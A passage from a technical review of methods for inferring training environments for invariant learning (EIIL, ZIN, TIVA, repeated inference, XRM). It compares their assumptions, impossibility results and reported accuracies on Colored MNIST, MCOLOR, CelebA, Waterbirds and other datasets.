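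Ghaznavi and colleagues found that a much cruder split also sometimes worked for their purpose. They put a linear classifier with random weights on top of a trained network's features and separated the examples it classified correctly from those it got wrong. Although the weights are random, the partition isn't, because similar images have similar features and so tend to fall on the same side.

### Random controls in other studies

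The random control in *Context is Environment* draws ICRM's training contexts from all environments pooled together. The table gives average accuracy in new environments, with 100 context examples at test time, over three runs.

| Dataset | ERM (%) | ICRM, pooled contexts (%) | ICRM, contexts from one environment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.3 | 80.9 | 87.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2 | 92.7 | 96.2 |
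| Camelyon17 | 68.6 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8 | 39.3 | 39.2 |

The largest improvement over ERM is 22 points, on Camelyon17, and the version with pooled contexts improves by the same amount. On FEMNIST the gain is 8.5 points, and about 7 of them disappear when the contexts are pooled. The paper suggests that on some datasets the model benefits from seeing other examples of the same or related classes, which pooled contexts supply just as well, and on others from seeing examples by the same writer. ICRM has no invariance penalty, so the numbers do not carry over to IRM or V-REx, but the Camelyon17 result shows that a method can improve greatly on ERM without any contribution from the environment labels.

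*Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) used a random control with a method closer to IRM. The task is visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture. Models often guess from the first few words of the question, answering "tennis" to one that begins "What sport" whatever the picture shows. The main test is VQA-CP, a dataset in which questions and answers are related differently in the training and test data.

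Teney and colleagues train one feature extractor for all environments and a separate linear classifier for each. A penalty on the variance of the classifiers' weights keeps those weights similar, and at test time the model uses their average. If a feature is equally useful in every environment, the classifiers can give it the same weight without fitting any environment less well. They built the environments from prior knowledge, existing annotations and unsupervised clustering, and report significant improvements on VQA-CP with all three. They write that random partitions should bring no benefit, and their experiments confirmed this.

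They conclude more generally that one cannot tell reliable correlations from spurious ones using the joint distribution of inputs and labels alone, so any improvement must come from the information used to build the environments. In 2020 they supported this by citing an attempt by Creager and colleagues to discover environments automatically, which they described as unsuccessful even on toy data. But the version of EIIL published in 2021 succeeds on Colored MNIST, using only the pooled data to produce both the reference model and the partition.

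This result weakens the argument but does not refute it. EIIL adds no data, but it relies on the added assumption that whatever ERM learns most readily should be removed. This assumption is true by construction on Colored MNIST. A random partition adds neither information nor an assumption, and in the experiments that include one as a control, it has not produced a benefit attributable to invariance.

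### V-REx and IB-IRM

The experiments in this section used IRMv1, its variant C-VIRMv1, group DRO, ICRM and the method with separate classifiers, but none used V-REx or IB-IRM. The case for using EIIL's environments with V-REx or IB-IRM therefore rests on the formulas and the results for related methods.

For V-REx, the census data allow a rough prediction. Suppose that a partition separated the people who fit the sex rule from those who contradict it, and that a model which ignores sex were wrong about 26% of the people in each group, in line with the 74% average above. The sex rule has risks of 0 and 1 in the two environments, hence a variance of 0.25, and an average risk of 0.06 over all records. With risks weighted by size, V-REx would prefer the model that ignores sex when

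$$0.06 + 0.25\,\beta > 0.26, \quad \text{that is, when } \beta > 0.8$$

If the code weights the two environments equally, V-REx would reject the sex rule even at $\beta = 0$, just as it rejects the colour classifier on the digits. A test of V-REx on inferred and random environments would therefore need the same third run as the IRM experiment, with inferred environments and no penalty.

The information bottleneck can raise accuracy by itself, so experiments with IB-IRM need one more run, in which IB-ERM is trained with the weights that the inferred environments imply. Only the difference in accuracy between that model and IB-IRM trained on the same environments would measure what the invariance penalty contributes.

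## When inferred environments point the wrong way

EIIL assumes that the reference model has learned the spurious feature, because the final model learns to drop whatever the reference model relied on, even if that was shape.

### How label noise changes the reference model

Creager and colleagues tested this assumption on Colored MNIST by varying the label noise, which is normally 0.25. Colour matches the label on 85% of the pooled training images at every noise level, while shape matches it on 75% at the standard noise level and 95% when the noise is 0.05. Shape becomes the better cue once the noise falls below 0.15.

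| Label noise | Shape agrees with the label on | Result at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | less than 80% | EIIL matches or beats IRM with hand-made environments |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 80% to 90% | EIIL is worse than IRM but better than ERM |
| Below 0.1 | more than 90% | ERM does well and EIIL fails |

At a noise level of 0.05, the most accurate rule is to classify every image by shape. A reference model that does this is wrong on 5% of the images, and EIIL puts those images in a separate environment. Shape is then right on every image in the larger environment and on none in the smaller one, while colour is right on about 85% in each. IRM therefore favours colour, which is wrong on 90% of the test images, even though ordinary training had already found the right feature.

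When Creager and colleagues replaced the ERM reference model with a hand-coded rule that uses only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level, so the failure comes from the reference model and not from the noise. The reference model also mattered in their regression problem, where they hand-coded mixtures of the causal and spurious features in different proportions. EIIL worked only when the spurious feature dominated the mixture.

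A rough calculation shows how strongly the reference model must favour the spurious feature. Suppose that, at the standard noise level, it follows colour on a random half of the images where colour and shape conflict, and shape on the other half. Splitting the data by its errors then makes the accuracy of shape differ by 59 points between the environments, but that of colour by only 40. Colour becomes the less stable cue only when the model follows it on more than about 60% of the conflicting images. Choe and colleagues found that IRMv1 relies more on whichever cue varies less, so a reference model that follows each cue on half of these images would push the final model towards colour. The reference model can still make some use of the invariant feature, which fits the success of EIIL on Waterbirds, where ERM already classifies most birds correctly.

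### Two processes, one dataset

A cleverer algorithm might seem able to study the pooled data and work out which cue to drop. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no algorithm can do this without further assumptions or information. Their example uses two binary features and a balanced binary label. To match Colored MNIST, call feature 1 shape and feature 2 colour. In the pooled data, the features and the label occur together in these proportions:

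| | Colour agrees with the label | Colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape agrees with the label** | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| **Shape disagrees** | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Two different processes, each with two environments of equal size, produce exactly these proportions. In one, shape determines the label with 25% noise, and the label determines colour with a reliability that depends on the environment. In the other, colour determines the label with 15% noise, and the reliability of shape depends on the environment.

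| | Shape agrees, environments 1 and 2 | Colour agrees, environments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is invariant | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| Colour is invariant | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |
| Either process, pooled | 75% | 85% |

With environment labels, IRM selects shape in one case and colour in the other. V-REx also selects colour when colour is invariant, at any penalty weight, because colour then has the lower average risk and its risk does not vary across environments. Without environment labels, the two datasets are statistically identical. An algorithm that sees only inputs and target labels must therefore behave the same way on both, so it gives the wrong answer on at least one, however much data it has.

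Lin and colleagues extend the argument to general distributions. They define the invariant features as the direct causes of the label, and write $X_v$ for these and $X_s$ for the spurious features. In the simplest case, with a single invariant feature, the proof starts from an identity that holds for every joint distribution:

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s)$$

Read from left to right, the right-hand side describes a way to generate the data with the roles of $X_v$ and $X_s$ reversed. First $X_s$ is drawn, then $Y$ is generated from $X_s$ and independent noise, and finally $X_v$ is generated from $X_s$ and $Y$. In this process $X_s$ causes the label and $X_v$ does not, yet the data have the original distribution. When there are several invariant features, the proof exchanges only one of them for the spurious features.

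The theorem firmly supports the earlier claim by Teney and colleagues that the joint distribution alone cannot separate reliable correlations from spurious ones. The two explanations may still differ in plausibility, because the reversed process may require a strange mechanism, such as a meadow that causes a photograph to contain a cow. The proof reconstructs only the pooled distribution and does not construct environments in which the new spurious feature varies, although the two-feature example does. The theorem rules out a method that works on every dataset without assumptions, but it leaves open methods that rely on knowledge about which mechanisms are plausible.

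### MCOLOR

Lin and colleagues built MCOLOR to test existing methods under the reversed process. It is a version of Colored MNIST in which colour determines the label and shape is spurious. Its pooled training data have the proportions above. At test time, shape agrees with the label on only 10% of images, while colour still agrees on 85%.

| Method | Colored MNIST, test accuracy (%) | MCOLOR, test accuracy (%) |
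|---|---|---|
| Model given only the invariant feature | 72.1 ± 0.1 | 85.0 ± 0.0 |
| ERM | 14.5 ± 0.1 | 80.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM, true environments | 66.4 ± 0.3 | 84.7 ± 0.3 |
| EIIL | 67.2 ± 3.3 | 17.8 ± 0.4 |
| Learning from failure (LFF) | 21.2 ± 0.4 | 74.2 ± 0.0 |

IRM with the true environments comes close to the best possible result on MCOLOR. ERM also does well, because the invariant cue is the more predictive one. EIIL scores 62 points below ERM.

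Colour is the better cue in both datasets, so the reference model follows it and EIIL splits each dataset by whether colour agrees with the label. On MCOLOR, this split makes shape look perfectly stable and colour unstable, the reverse of the pattern in the true environments, so IRM learns shape.

The accuracies suggest that EIIL learned nearly the same model on both datasets. Assuming that the model treats test images like similar training images, its training and test accuracies imply that, when the cues conflict, it follows shape about 87% of the time on Colored MNIST and 90% on MCOLOR. The theorem predicts this agreement, because EIIL received the same information in both cases.

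The error would carry over to V-REx. With the inferred environments and risks weighted by size, V-REx prefers shape once $\beta$ exceeds 0.4, whether or not shape is the invariant feature. If it is not, raising the penalty weight to improve a disappointing model would only strengthen the preference for the wrong feature.

### When the invariant feature is the stronger one

Lin and colleagues also tested EIIL on synthetic data that change over time. An invariant feature agrees with the label at a constant rate of 80% or 90%. A spurious feature agrees with it at a rate of 99.9% in the first half of the period and 70%, 80% or 90% in the second. They averaged test accuracy over four new environments, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label at rates from 99.9% to 10%.

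The table sorts their six settings by how much more reliable the spurious feature is than the invariant one, averaged over the training period. These reliability rates leave out the Gaussian noise added to the features.

| Invariant feature agrees | Spurious feature agrees, on average | Spurious minus invariant (points) | ERM (%) | EIIL (%) | IRM, true environments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
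| 90% | 85% | −5 | 75.4 | 38.4 | 87.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 68.7 | 50.8 | 86.6 |
| 90% | 95% | +5 | 60.6 | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| 80% | 85% | +5 | 59.7 | 64.9 | 78.0 |
| 80% | 90% | +10 | 55.9 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| 80% | 95% | +15 | 52.9 | 70.1 | 73.8 |

EIIL's margin over ERM rises steadily down the table, from −37 points to +17. EIIL beats ERM in the four settings where the spurious feature is the more reliable of the two, and does worse in the others. The label-noise experiment showed the same pattern on different data.

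The 38.4% in the top row is below the roughly 52% that a rule using only the spurious feature would average over the four test environments. The final model must therefore sometimes have given the opposite answer when both features pointed to the same label. A likely reason is that the reference model used both features, as Lin and colleagues suspect. Both features would then tend to point to the wrong label on the examples it misclassified, and giving those few examples as much weight as all the others can train a model to predict the opposite label when the features agree.

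EIIL also failed on real house prices. Lin and colleagues trained on houses built in 1950 or earlier, tested on newer ones, and normalised prices within each year of construction. The mean squared error on the newer houses was 0.48 for ERM and 0.96 for EIIL. If the normalisation gave the prices a variance of 1, EIIL was hardly better than predicting the average price for every house. Adding the year of construction to EIIL's inputs did not help.

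### Partitions that depend on the label

Part of the problem is that EIIL assigns each example to an environment separately, so the assignment can depend on the label in any way, unlike a partition by country or date.

Lin and colleagues express the restriction that a partition should obey as the *invariance-preserving condition*. Let $Z$ be the information from which a method builds environments, such as the time or place of each photograph, and let $\rho$ be any rule that turns $Z$ into an environment assignment. The condition is

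$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho$$

where $H(Y \mid X_v)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once one knows the invariant features. In words, someone who already knows the invariant features must learn nothing more about the label from the environment. If the environment does carry extra information, the best prediction from the invariant features changes between environments, and an invariance penalty counts against them.

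A method that can assign each example to any environment violates the condition, because it could use the label itself as the environment. On Colored MNIST, knowing the shape leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label, and also knowing the class-based environment removes all of it.

The condition covers every partition a method could choose, so a method can violate it and still find a good partition. Splitting Colored MNIST by whether colour agrees with the label leaves the uncertainty at 0.81 bits, because shape matches the label equally often in both environments. Lin and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary for their own objective, which searches for the worst partition while the final model trains. EIIL uses the reference model to fix its partition before that training, so the proof does not apply to it directly, but it does explain why EIIL has no general guarantee.

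Lin and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops when the condition fails, using synthetic data where the spurious feature's reliability depends on location. Their method averaged 78.8% test accuracy when it inferred environments from location and 71.1% when it inferred them from the inputs and labels. In the worst test environment, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 58.9%. ERM averaged 56.2% and reached 16.6% in the worst environment, so inferring environments from inputs and labels was still a large improvement over ERM, despite having no guarantee, in this setting where the spurious feature was the more reliable one.

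#### One class per environment

The extreme case is to split the data by class. This split maximises the objective Creager and colleagues use for binning, whatever the reference model has learned.

It also leaves no feature invariant. Among images of any given shape or colour, the average label is 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Even a representation that ignores its input fails the invariance constraint, because the average label differs between the environments. The group sufficiency gap is 1, as it is for the useful split by colour agreement, so a large gap does not prove that a partition is useful.

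The practical penalties, V-REx and IRMv1, respond differently. On Colored MNIST, colour is right on 85% of images in each class and shape on 75%. A colour model therefore has equal risks in the two environments, and at 85% confidence its IRMv1 gradient is zero in both. The same is true of a shape model at 75% confidence. Neither model is penalised, so training returns the ERM solution, which uses colour. On a dataset where one class is harder than the other, the penalties would act on that difference in difficulty, which may be unrelated to the spurious feature.

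On CivilComments, where EIIL's reference model was a constant classifier, EIIL split the comments by class. The gradient search would have done the same. When a reference model gives the same output for every comment, the derivative that guides the search has one sign for toxic comments and the opposite sign for the rest. Counting the examples of each class in each inferred environment reveals the problem.

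### What a correct partition cannot repair

A method that finds the right environments can still produce a model that relies on spurious features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies IRM with known environments and unlimited data. In its data model, the label shifts the means of Gaussian features. The shift is the same in every environment for the invariant features and differs between environments for the others, called environmental features.

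If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if and only if the number of training environments exceeds the number of environmental dimensions. Otherwise, some combination of the environmental features looks invariant. Suppose there are two environmental features, each with variance 1. Their averages for label +1 are (2, 1) in one environment and (1, 2) in the other, and their averages for label −1 are the negatives of these.

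The best coefficient for predicting the label from the first feature alone is 4 in one environment and 2 in the other, so IRM can detect that this feature is unstable. The best coefficient for the sum of the two features is 3 in both environments, so the sum passes IRM's test. The sum also adds information about the label, so a model that includes it has a lower training risk than the invariant predictor. In a new environment where the averages are (−2, −1), the sum points to the wrong label. IRM could detect that the sum is unstable if it had a third training environment with different averages, such as (1, 1).

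Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor using only environmental features can have a lower error rate in the training environments than the invariant predictor, if those features are informative enough. Colored MNIST, with one spurious feature and two environments, has enough environments to meet their threshold. Photographs probably have many environmental dimensions, but EIIL normally produces only two environments. The theorem does not cover environments made by sorting examples by a model's errors, but it gives a reason to doubt that a single two-way split can expose every shortcut.

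For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and all features everywhere else. The share of training inputs on which it differs from the invariant predictor shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental dimensions. With 100 dimensions and one reasonable definition of "close", the share is about four in a million. The predictor's IRM penalty is correspondingly tiny. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like the ERM solution on nearly every input, and if the environmental features reverse strongly enough, it is wrong almost every time. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive similar results for alternatives to IRM, including the variance penalty of V-REx.

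This proves that such a predictor exists but does not show that gradient descent would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction needs training environments that barely overlap, so that a representation can in effect memorise where each one lies.

#### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues found a problem that does not require many dimensions or separate environments. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, shape and colour, with the label coded as +1 or −1 and half the squared error as the loss. In their example, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% at test time.

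| Predictor | Loss in the training environments | Loss at test time |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM, which uses only shape | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 as $\lambda$ grows without limit | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 does worse than ERM here because it tests each environment with a single number, the gradient with respect to the output scale. Let the model output $a$ when shape and colour both point to +1, and $b$ when shape points to +1 and colour to −1, with the signs reversed for the opposite images. If colour misleads on a share $\beta_e$ of the images in environment $e$, the gradient there is zero when

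$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta_e)\,a^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta_e)\,b^2 = (0.9 - \beta_e)\,a + (\beta_e - 0.1)\,b$$

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another leaves

$$(a - b)(a + b - 1.25) = 0$$

One solution is $a = b$, so colour has no effect on the output. The other, $a + b = 1.25$, allows a model with $a \approx 0.96$ and $b \approx 0.29$, whose output depends heavily on colour. This model's gradient is zero in every environment of this kind, however many one adds, and its training loss is lower than the shape model's. As $\lambda$ rises, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the ERM solution to this model and relies more and more on colour.

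All three predictors in the table choose a class by shape, so they make the same number of errors, and the damage is to their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although IRMv1 was clearly better on the original version. In practice, the theoretical failure showed up as IRMv1 losing its advantage over ERM, and it became more visible when they used a network that processes shape and colour separately.

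An error split could in principle repair this example if it divided the images by colour agreement, but EIIL would not find that split, because shape is the stronger cue here and an ERM reference follows it. Kamath and colleagues calculate that the IRMv1 limit selects the shape model if colour misleads on between 29% and 71% of images, on average over the environments. Splitting by colour agreement would bring that average to 50% if the environments count equally. If the code weights them by size, the average is still 22.5% and the failure remains.

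When two features are both invariant, exact IRM picks the one with the lower training loss, which may do worse in new environments. In an example by Kamath and colleagues, one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, while another has a slightly lower loss in the training environments but nearly 0.50 elsewhere. Sampling noise is a more serious problem for exact IRM. Kamath and colleagues took three environments where the constraint selects the right predictor, and changed the reliabilities of shape and colour by half a percentage point or less. With the constraint enforced exactly, the only remaining solution was to output zero for every image.

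### Where the assumption is plausible

Every method that learns from pooled data relies on some assumption, so the impossibility theorem does not make EIIL useless. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state their assumptions openly. EIIL's assumption about what to discard is reasonable for bird photographs, where backgrounds are easy to learn and people label the bird. It would be a poor one for scans in which the disease itself is the most clearly visible feature.

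EIIL succeeded in one of Lin and colleagues' own experiments. The task was to identify the type of land cover, such as grassland, from satellite measurements, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. EIIL reached 64.8% accuracy in Africa, against 58.3% for ERM, but was about three points less accurate than ERM on data like the training data. Lin and colleagues conjecture that the reference model had learned the spurious features, as EIIL requires, but warn that nothing guarantees this.

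On the digit tasks, EIIL gains about 53 points over ERM when colour is spurious and loses about 62 when colour is invariant. Someone who knew only the pooled data would therefore expect EIIL to do better than ERM only if they thought colour had more than a roughly 54% chance of being spurious. This threshold depends on the test sets, both of which reverse the spurious feature almost completely, but one can do the same calculation with estimates for another task.

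A small amount of data from changed conditions can replace some of this guesswork. Creager and colleagues suggest using validation data that capture the expected kind of shift, and a reference model whose accuracy drops sharply between the training and validation data. ERM's accuracy falls from 86.4% in training to 14.5% at test on Colored MNIST, but only from 86.3% to 80.1% on MCOLOR. Such a small drop would be a warning not to build environments from ERM's errors.

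## Other ways to obtain environments

The errors of an ERM model are a poor basis for inferring environments when ERM may have learned the invariant feature first. Some datasets include more useful information, such as the coordinates of satellite measurements, the dates of sales records, or the times usually stored with digital photographs. Others contain only inputs and labels, and by the impossibility theorem any method that uses only these must add an assumption. Several methods replace EIIL's assumption with a different one, so they fail on different data.

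### Time, place and other side information

Lin and colleagues call their method ZIN, after the letter $Z$ that stands for the side information. A small neural network $\rho$ takes the side information of an example, such as its date, and returns $K$ probabilities, one for each environment. It receives neither the input nor the label, so it can sort examples by class only if the side information reveals the class. The objective is

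$$\min_{w,\,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ R_{\rho,k}(w \circ \Phi) - R_{\rho,k}(w_k \circ \Phi) \Big]$$

Here $R$ is the average loss over all examples. In $R_{\rho,k}$, each example's loss is multiplied by its probability of belonging to environment $k$. All environments share the classifier $w$, while $w_k$ uses the same features but is trained for environment $k$ alone. The bracket measures how much the loss in environment $k$ could fall if it had its own classifier. IRM's constraint requires this reduction to be zero in every environment.

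The maximisation searches for the partition in which separate classifiers lower the loss the most, and the minimisation discards the features that make this reduction possible. Unlike EIIL, ZIN revises the partition while the final model trains, so it needs no reference model. Lin and colleagues' experiments use a first-order approximation of the objective and two environments by default, though changing the number of environments made little difference.

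With cross-entropy as the loss and a hard partition, the penalty equals $H(Y \mid \Phi) - H(Y \mid \Phi, \rho(Z))$, the information the environment adds about the label beyond what the features provide. If each image in Colored MNIST came with a record of whether it belongs to environment A or B, the penalty would be about 0.012 bits for a representation that keeps both colour and shape. It would be zero for shape alone, but dropping colour raises the average loss from 0.51 to 0.81 bits. $\lambda$ would therefore have to exceed about 24 for ZIN's objective to favour shape alone.

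The method depends on two conditions. One is the invariance-preserving condition, by which the side information must add nothing about the label for someone who knows the invariant features. The other requires some partition to expose each spurious feature. For every spurious feature $X_s^k$ there must be a rule $\rho$ and a constant $C > 0$ such that

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C$$

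If the link between cows and grass is equally strong in every month of the year, no partition of the photographs by month will penalise the model for using grass. The model will keep relying on grass because it improves prediction.

Lin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are sufficient for ZIN to find the invariant features, given some further assumptions and a suitable $\lambda$, and that both are necessary. The proof covers selecting features from a list and extends to linear mixtures. They acknowledge as a limitation that there is no such guarantee for the nonlinear feature extractors that image tasks require.

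#### Choosing the side variable

A variable that directly causes the label, or that the label causes, is unsuitable because it carries information about the label that the invariant features lack. For a model that diagnoses a disease from scans, the make of the scanner might be suitable, but the ward the patient went to afterwards would not be, because it depends on the diagnosis. A random serial number meets the first condition but fails the second, since any partition based on it is random. Lin and colleagues advise using all side variables that meet the first condition.

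Their experiment on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, shows why the number matters. The task is to recognise a smile, and they selected the images so that smiling is spuriously correlated with gender. Instead of gender labels, ZIN received seven other annotations as side information: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes and chubby.

| Method | Average test accuracy (%) | Worst-case test accuracy (%) |
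|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 | 47.6 |
| EIIL | 71.5 | 50.5 |
| ZIN, one attribute | 70.8 | 47.6 |
| ZIN, four attributes | 75.2 | 63.5 |
| ZIN, seven attributes | 76.3 | 67.3 |
| Group DRO, environments based on gender | 74.3 | 58.1 |
| IRM, environments based on gender | 78.4 | 75.0 |

With one attribute, ZIN does no better than ERM, probably because that attribute allowed no partition whose parts differed much in the link between gender and smiling. With seven attributes, ZIN closes about 70% of the gap in worst-case accuracy between ERM and IRM with gender labels.

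At least one of the seven attributes, "high cheekbones", looks doubtful by Lin and colleagues' rule. Smiling lifts the cheeks, so annotators may well have ticked it more often for smiling faces, which would make it an effect of the label. The good result suggests that ZIN can tolerate some violation of the condition. ZIN also required seven annotations for every portrait, which is a lot of work unless they already exist.

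The year of construction is a more natural choice for the house prices on which EIIL did badly. Prices are normalised within each year, so the year alone is little help in predicting them. ZIN's mean squared error on the newer houses was 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ERM. IRM reached 0.45 when Lin and colleagues divided the training houses by hand into five decades, so a learned partition can beat a reasonable manual one based on the same variable.

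On the land-cover task, ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy in Africa with latitude and longitude as side information, slightly more than EIIL. With six climate variables, it reached only 62.5%. Lin and colleagues say this is because climate helps to predict what grows on a piece of land, which violates the first condition. The clearest result came from their synthetic data that change over time, where time is a valid side variable by construction. There, ZIN came within 0.3 points of IRM with the true environments in all six settings, including those where EIIL did worse than ERM.

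### Finding a side variable among the inputs

Checking ZIN's first condition requires some knowledge of what causes the label. *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin et al., 2023) proposes a method, TIVA, for finding a suitable variable automatically. TIVA searches for a part of the input that is statistically independent of the label and uses it in place of $Z$. For example, suppose two countries differ both in how often cows stand on pasture and in how bright their photographs are. If brightness is unrelated to the animal, it can be used in place of the country.

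A variable that is independent of the label cannot be a direct or indirect effect of it. Once all the direct causes of the label are known, only its effects can add information about it. Since the direct causes are the invariant features, a variable that is independent of the label satisfies ZIN's first condition. The variable that TIVA finds must still satisfy the second condition, which is that the reliability of every spurious feature varies with it.

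The first step relies on *faithfulness*, the assumption that variables are independent in the data only if the causal graph implies it, and never because two influences happen to cancel. Colored MNIST shows how this can fail. Shape and colour point to the same class on 67.5% of the pooled images, whatever the label, so whether they agree is independent of the label. But shape and agreement together determine the colour. Splitting the images by this agreement would make colour look like the more stable cue, because shape would be right on 94% of one environment and 35% of the other, while colour would be right on 94% and 65%.

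TIVA-s, the version of TIVA for tables of numbers, learns which columns help to predict the label and keeps the rest as side information. It cannot combine columns to compute, for example, whether two cues agree. TIVA-f, the version for images and other complex inputs, trains an encoder against a second network that is trained to predict the label from the encoder's output. A third network must be able to reconstruct the input from that output and a separate code. This encoder could in principle compute whether two cues agree, because the second network could not predict the label from their agreement.

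| | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | TIVA-s | TIVA-f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst-case accuracy (%) | 47.6 | 50.5 | 67.3 | 45.7 | 60.3 |
| House prices, mean squared error | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Land cover in Africa, accuracy (%) | 58.3 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 68.3 |

On house prices and land cover, TIVA does at least as well as ZIN without anyone specifying the side variable. However, the land-cover inputs included latitude and longitude, so a good side variable was available. On CelebA, only TIVA-f improves on ERM. Tan and colleagues' results for the other methods exactly match those of Lin and colleagues, so they were probably copied. Some of the differences between TIVA and these methods may therefore come from other training details, such as the pre-trained network that supplied TIVA's image features.

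TIVA also did poorly on synthetic data that change over time when the spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in one period and 90% in the other, and the invariant feature agreed 80% of the time. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was below 35% in both versions, compared with 64.7% for ZIN, which received the time directly, and 59.4% for EIIL. TIVA would also have little information to use on the original Colored MNIST, because colour is the only visible feature of an image that differs systematically between environments A and B.

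### Strengthening the reference model's bias

EIIL's approach is sound if the spurious feature is known to be the stronger one, but it still needs a reference model that relies on that feature completely. Mishra and Liu (2022), in *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to get one by running the inference several times. After the first split, they train a new ERM model on only the larger environment, use it as the reference model for another split, and repeat. They then train an invariant learner on the last partition. In their experiments, performance usually levelled off within nine rounds.

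The running example shows why repetition can help. Suppose the first reference model follows colour on 70% of the images where colour and shape conflict, and shape on the rest. The larger environment contains the images that this model classified correctly. Colour is right on 82% of the conflicting images there, compared with 65% in the pooled data, and this pushes the next model further towards colour. Repetition amplifies a bias towards shape in the same way. If the first model follows colour on only 30% of the conflicting images, colour is right on 45% of those in the larger environment, and the next model will tend towards shape.

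Mishra and Liu's corresponding assumption is that the spurious feature shares more information with the label than the invariant feature does. They conjecture that a further round then widens the difference, and they support this with experiments.

One dataset placed MNIST digits on ten photographs from CIFAR. Each digit had its own background, but about 1.5% of the training images used a different one. At test time, every digit appeared on an unfamiliar background. Each round of inference moved more of the images with unusual backgrounds into the smaller environment, as intended. Repeated inference substantially outperformed EIIL on this dataset, while IRM with the hand-made environments did no better than ERM.

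On Colored MNIST, results varied less between runs but the improvement was insignificant, because the first ERM model already follows colour closely. When Mishra and Liu raised the share of unusual backgrounds to about 15%, ERM did best. Repeated inference still beat EIIL but fell behind IRM with the hand-made environments. Mishra and Liu suspect that so many unusual backgrounds made ERM rely more on the digits themselves, so the first reference model was too far from one that uses only spurious features.

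Mishra and Liu also trained an ordinary classifier that gave the two inferred environments equal total weight, with no invariance penalty. To their surprise, it matched IRM. This result agrees with the census experiment, where reweighting accounted for most of the gain from EIIL.

### XRM and the need for annotated validation data

Repeated inference does not settle when to stop training each reference model or how to choose its other settings. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the fundamental weakness of methods that split data by training error. Such methods work only if the reference model is just good enough to learn the spurious feature, and finding that point usually takes a validation set with group labels, which the user is assumed not to have. A user with even a small set of these labels could instead retrain the last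 layer of an ordinary network, which already gives some of the best known worst-group accuracies.

Pezeshki and colleagues compiled the following worst-group accuracies. The figures for EIIL come from earlier papers.

| Method | Group labels used to choose settings | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL with group DRO | yes | 78.7 | 77.8 | 70.0 |
| EIIL with group DRO | no | 64.5 | 41.7 | 64.7 |
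| ERM | no | 70.4 | 63.3 | 70.7 |
| XRM with group DRO | no | 86.1 | 88.5 | 72.8 |

EIIL does worse than ERM on all three datasets when its settings are chosen without group labels, so most of its published success on photographs depends on those labels.

Pezeshki and colleagues propose cross-risk minimisation (XRM), which trains two networks, called twins, each on a random half of the training data. The halves are not themselves environments, but they ensure that each training example has one twin that never trained on it and so cannot have memorised it. If that twin misclassifies the example, the example probably contradicts what the twin learned from its own half.

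Holding data out is not sufficient, because an ERM model classifies many atypical examples correctly even when it has not seen them. XRM therefore makes the twins more biased during training. At each step, it takes the prediction of the twin that did not train on the example. If this prediction differs from the current label, XRM changes the label to match it with probability

$$\Big(p - \frac{1}{c}\Big) \cdot \frac{c}{c-1}$$

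where $p$ is the confidence of the prediction and $c$ the number of classes. With two classes this is $2p - 1$, so a prediction made with 85% confidence changes the label 70% of the time, and a guess at 50% never does. On Colored MNIST, the changed labels mostly belong to images on which colour misleads. As these labels come to match the colour, colour predicts the new labels ever better, and the twins rely on it more.

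After training, one environment contains every example that at least one twin classifies differently from its original label, and the other contains the rest. The same rule sorts validation examples, which neither twin has trained on. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the twins' settings that produce the most changed labels at the end of training. On Waterbirds, the number of changed labels rose with the worst-group accuracy of the final model, and almost all of these labels belonged to birds on atypical backgrounds.

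Finding the environments takes about as long as one ERM training run. On Waterbirds, it took ten minutes, compared with 20 hours for learning to split, a competing method.

#### Results with XRM's environments

Pezeshki and colleagues trained group DRO on seven datasets, once with XRM's environments and once with human group labels. Worst-group accuracy averaged 77.3% with XRM's environments and 70.8% with the human labels. This lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where group DRO scores 69.5% with XRM's environments and 10.2% with the human labels, which lead it to rely on colour. On the other six datasets, group DRO averages 78.6% with XRM's environments, 80.9% with the human labels, and 71.3% with only the class labels.

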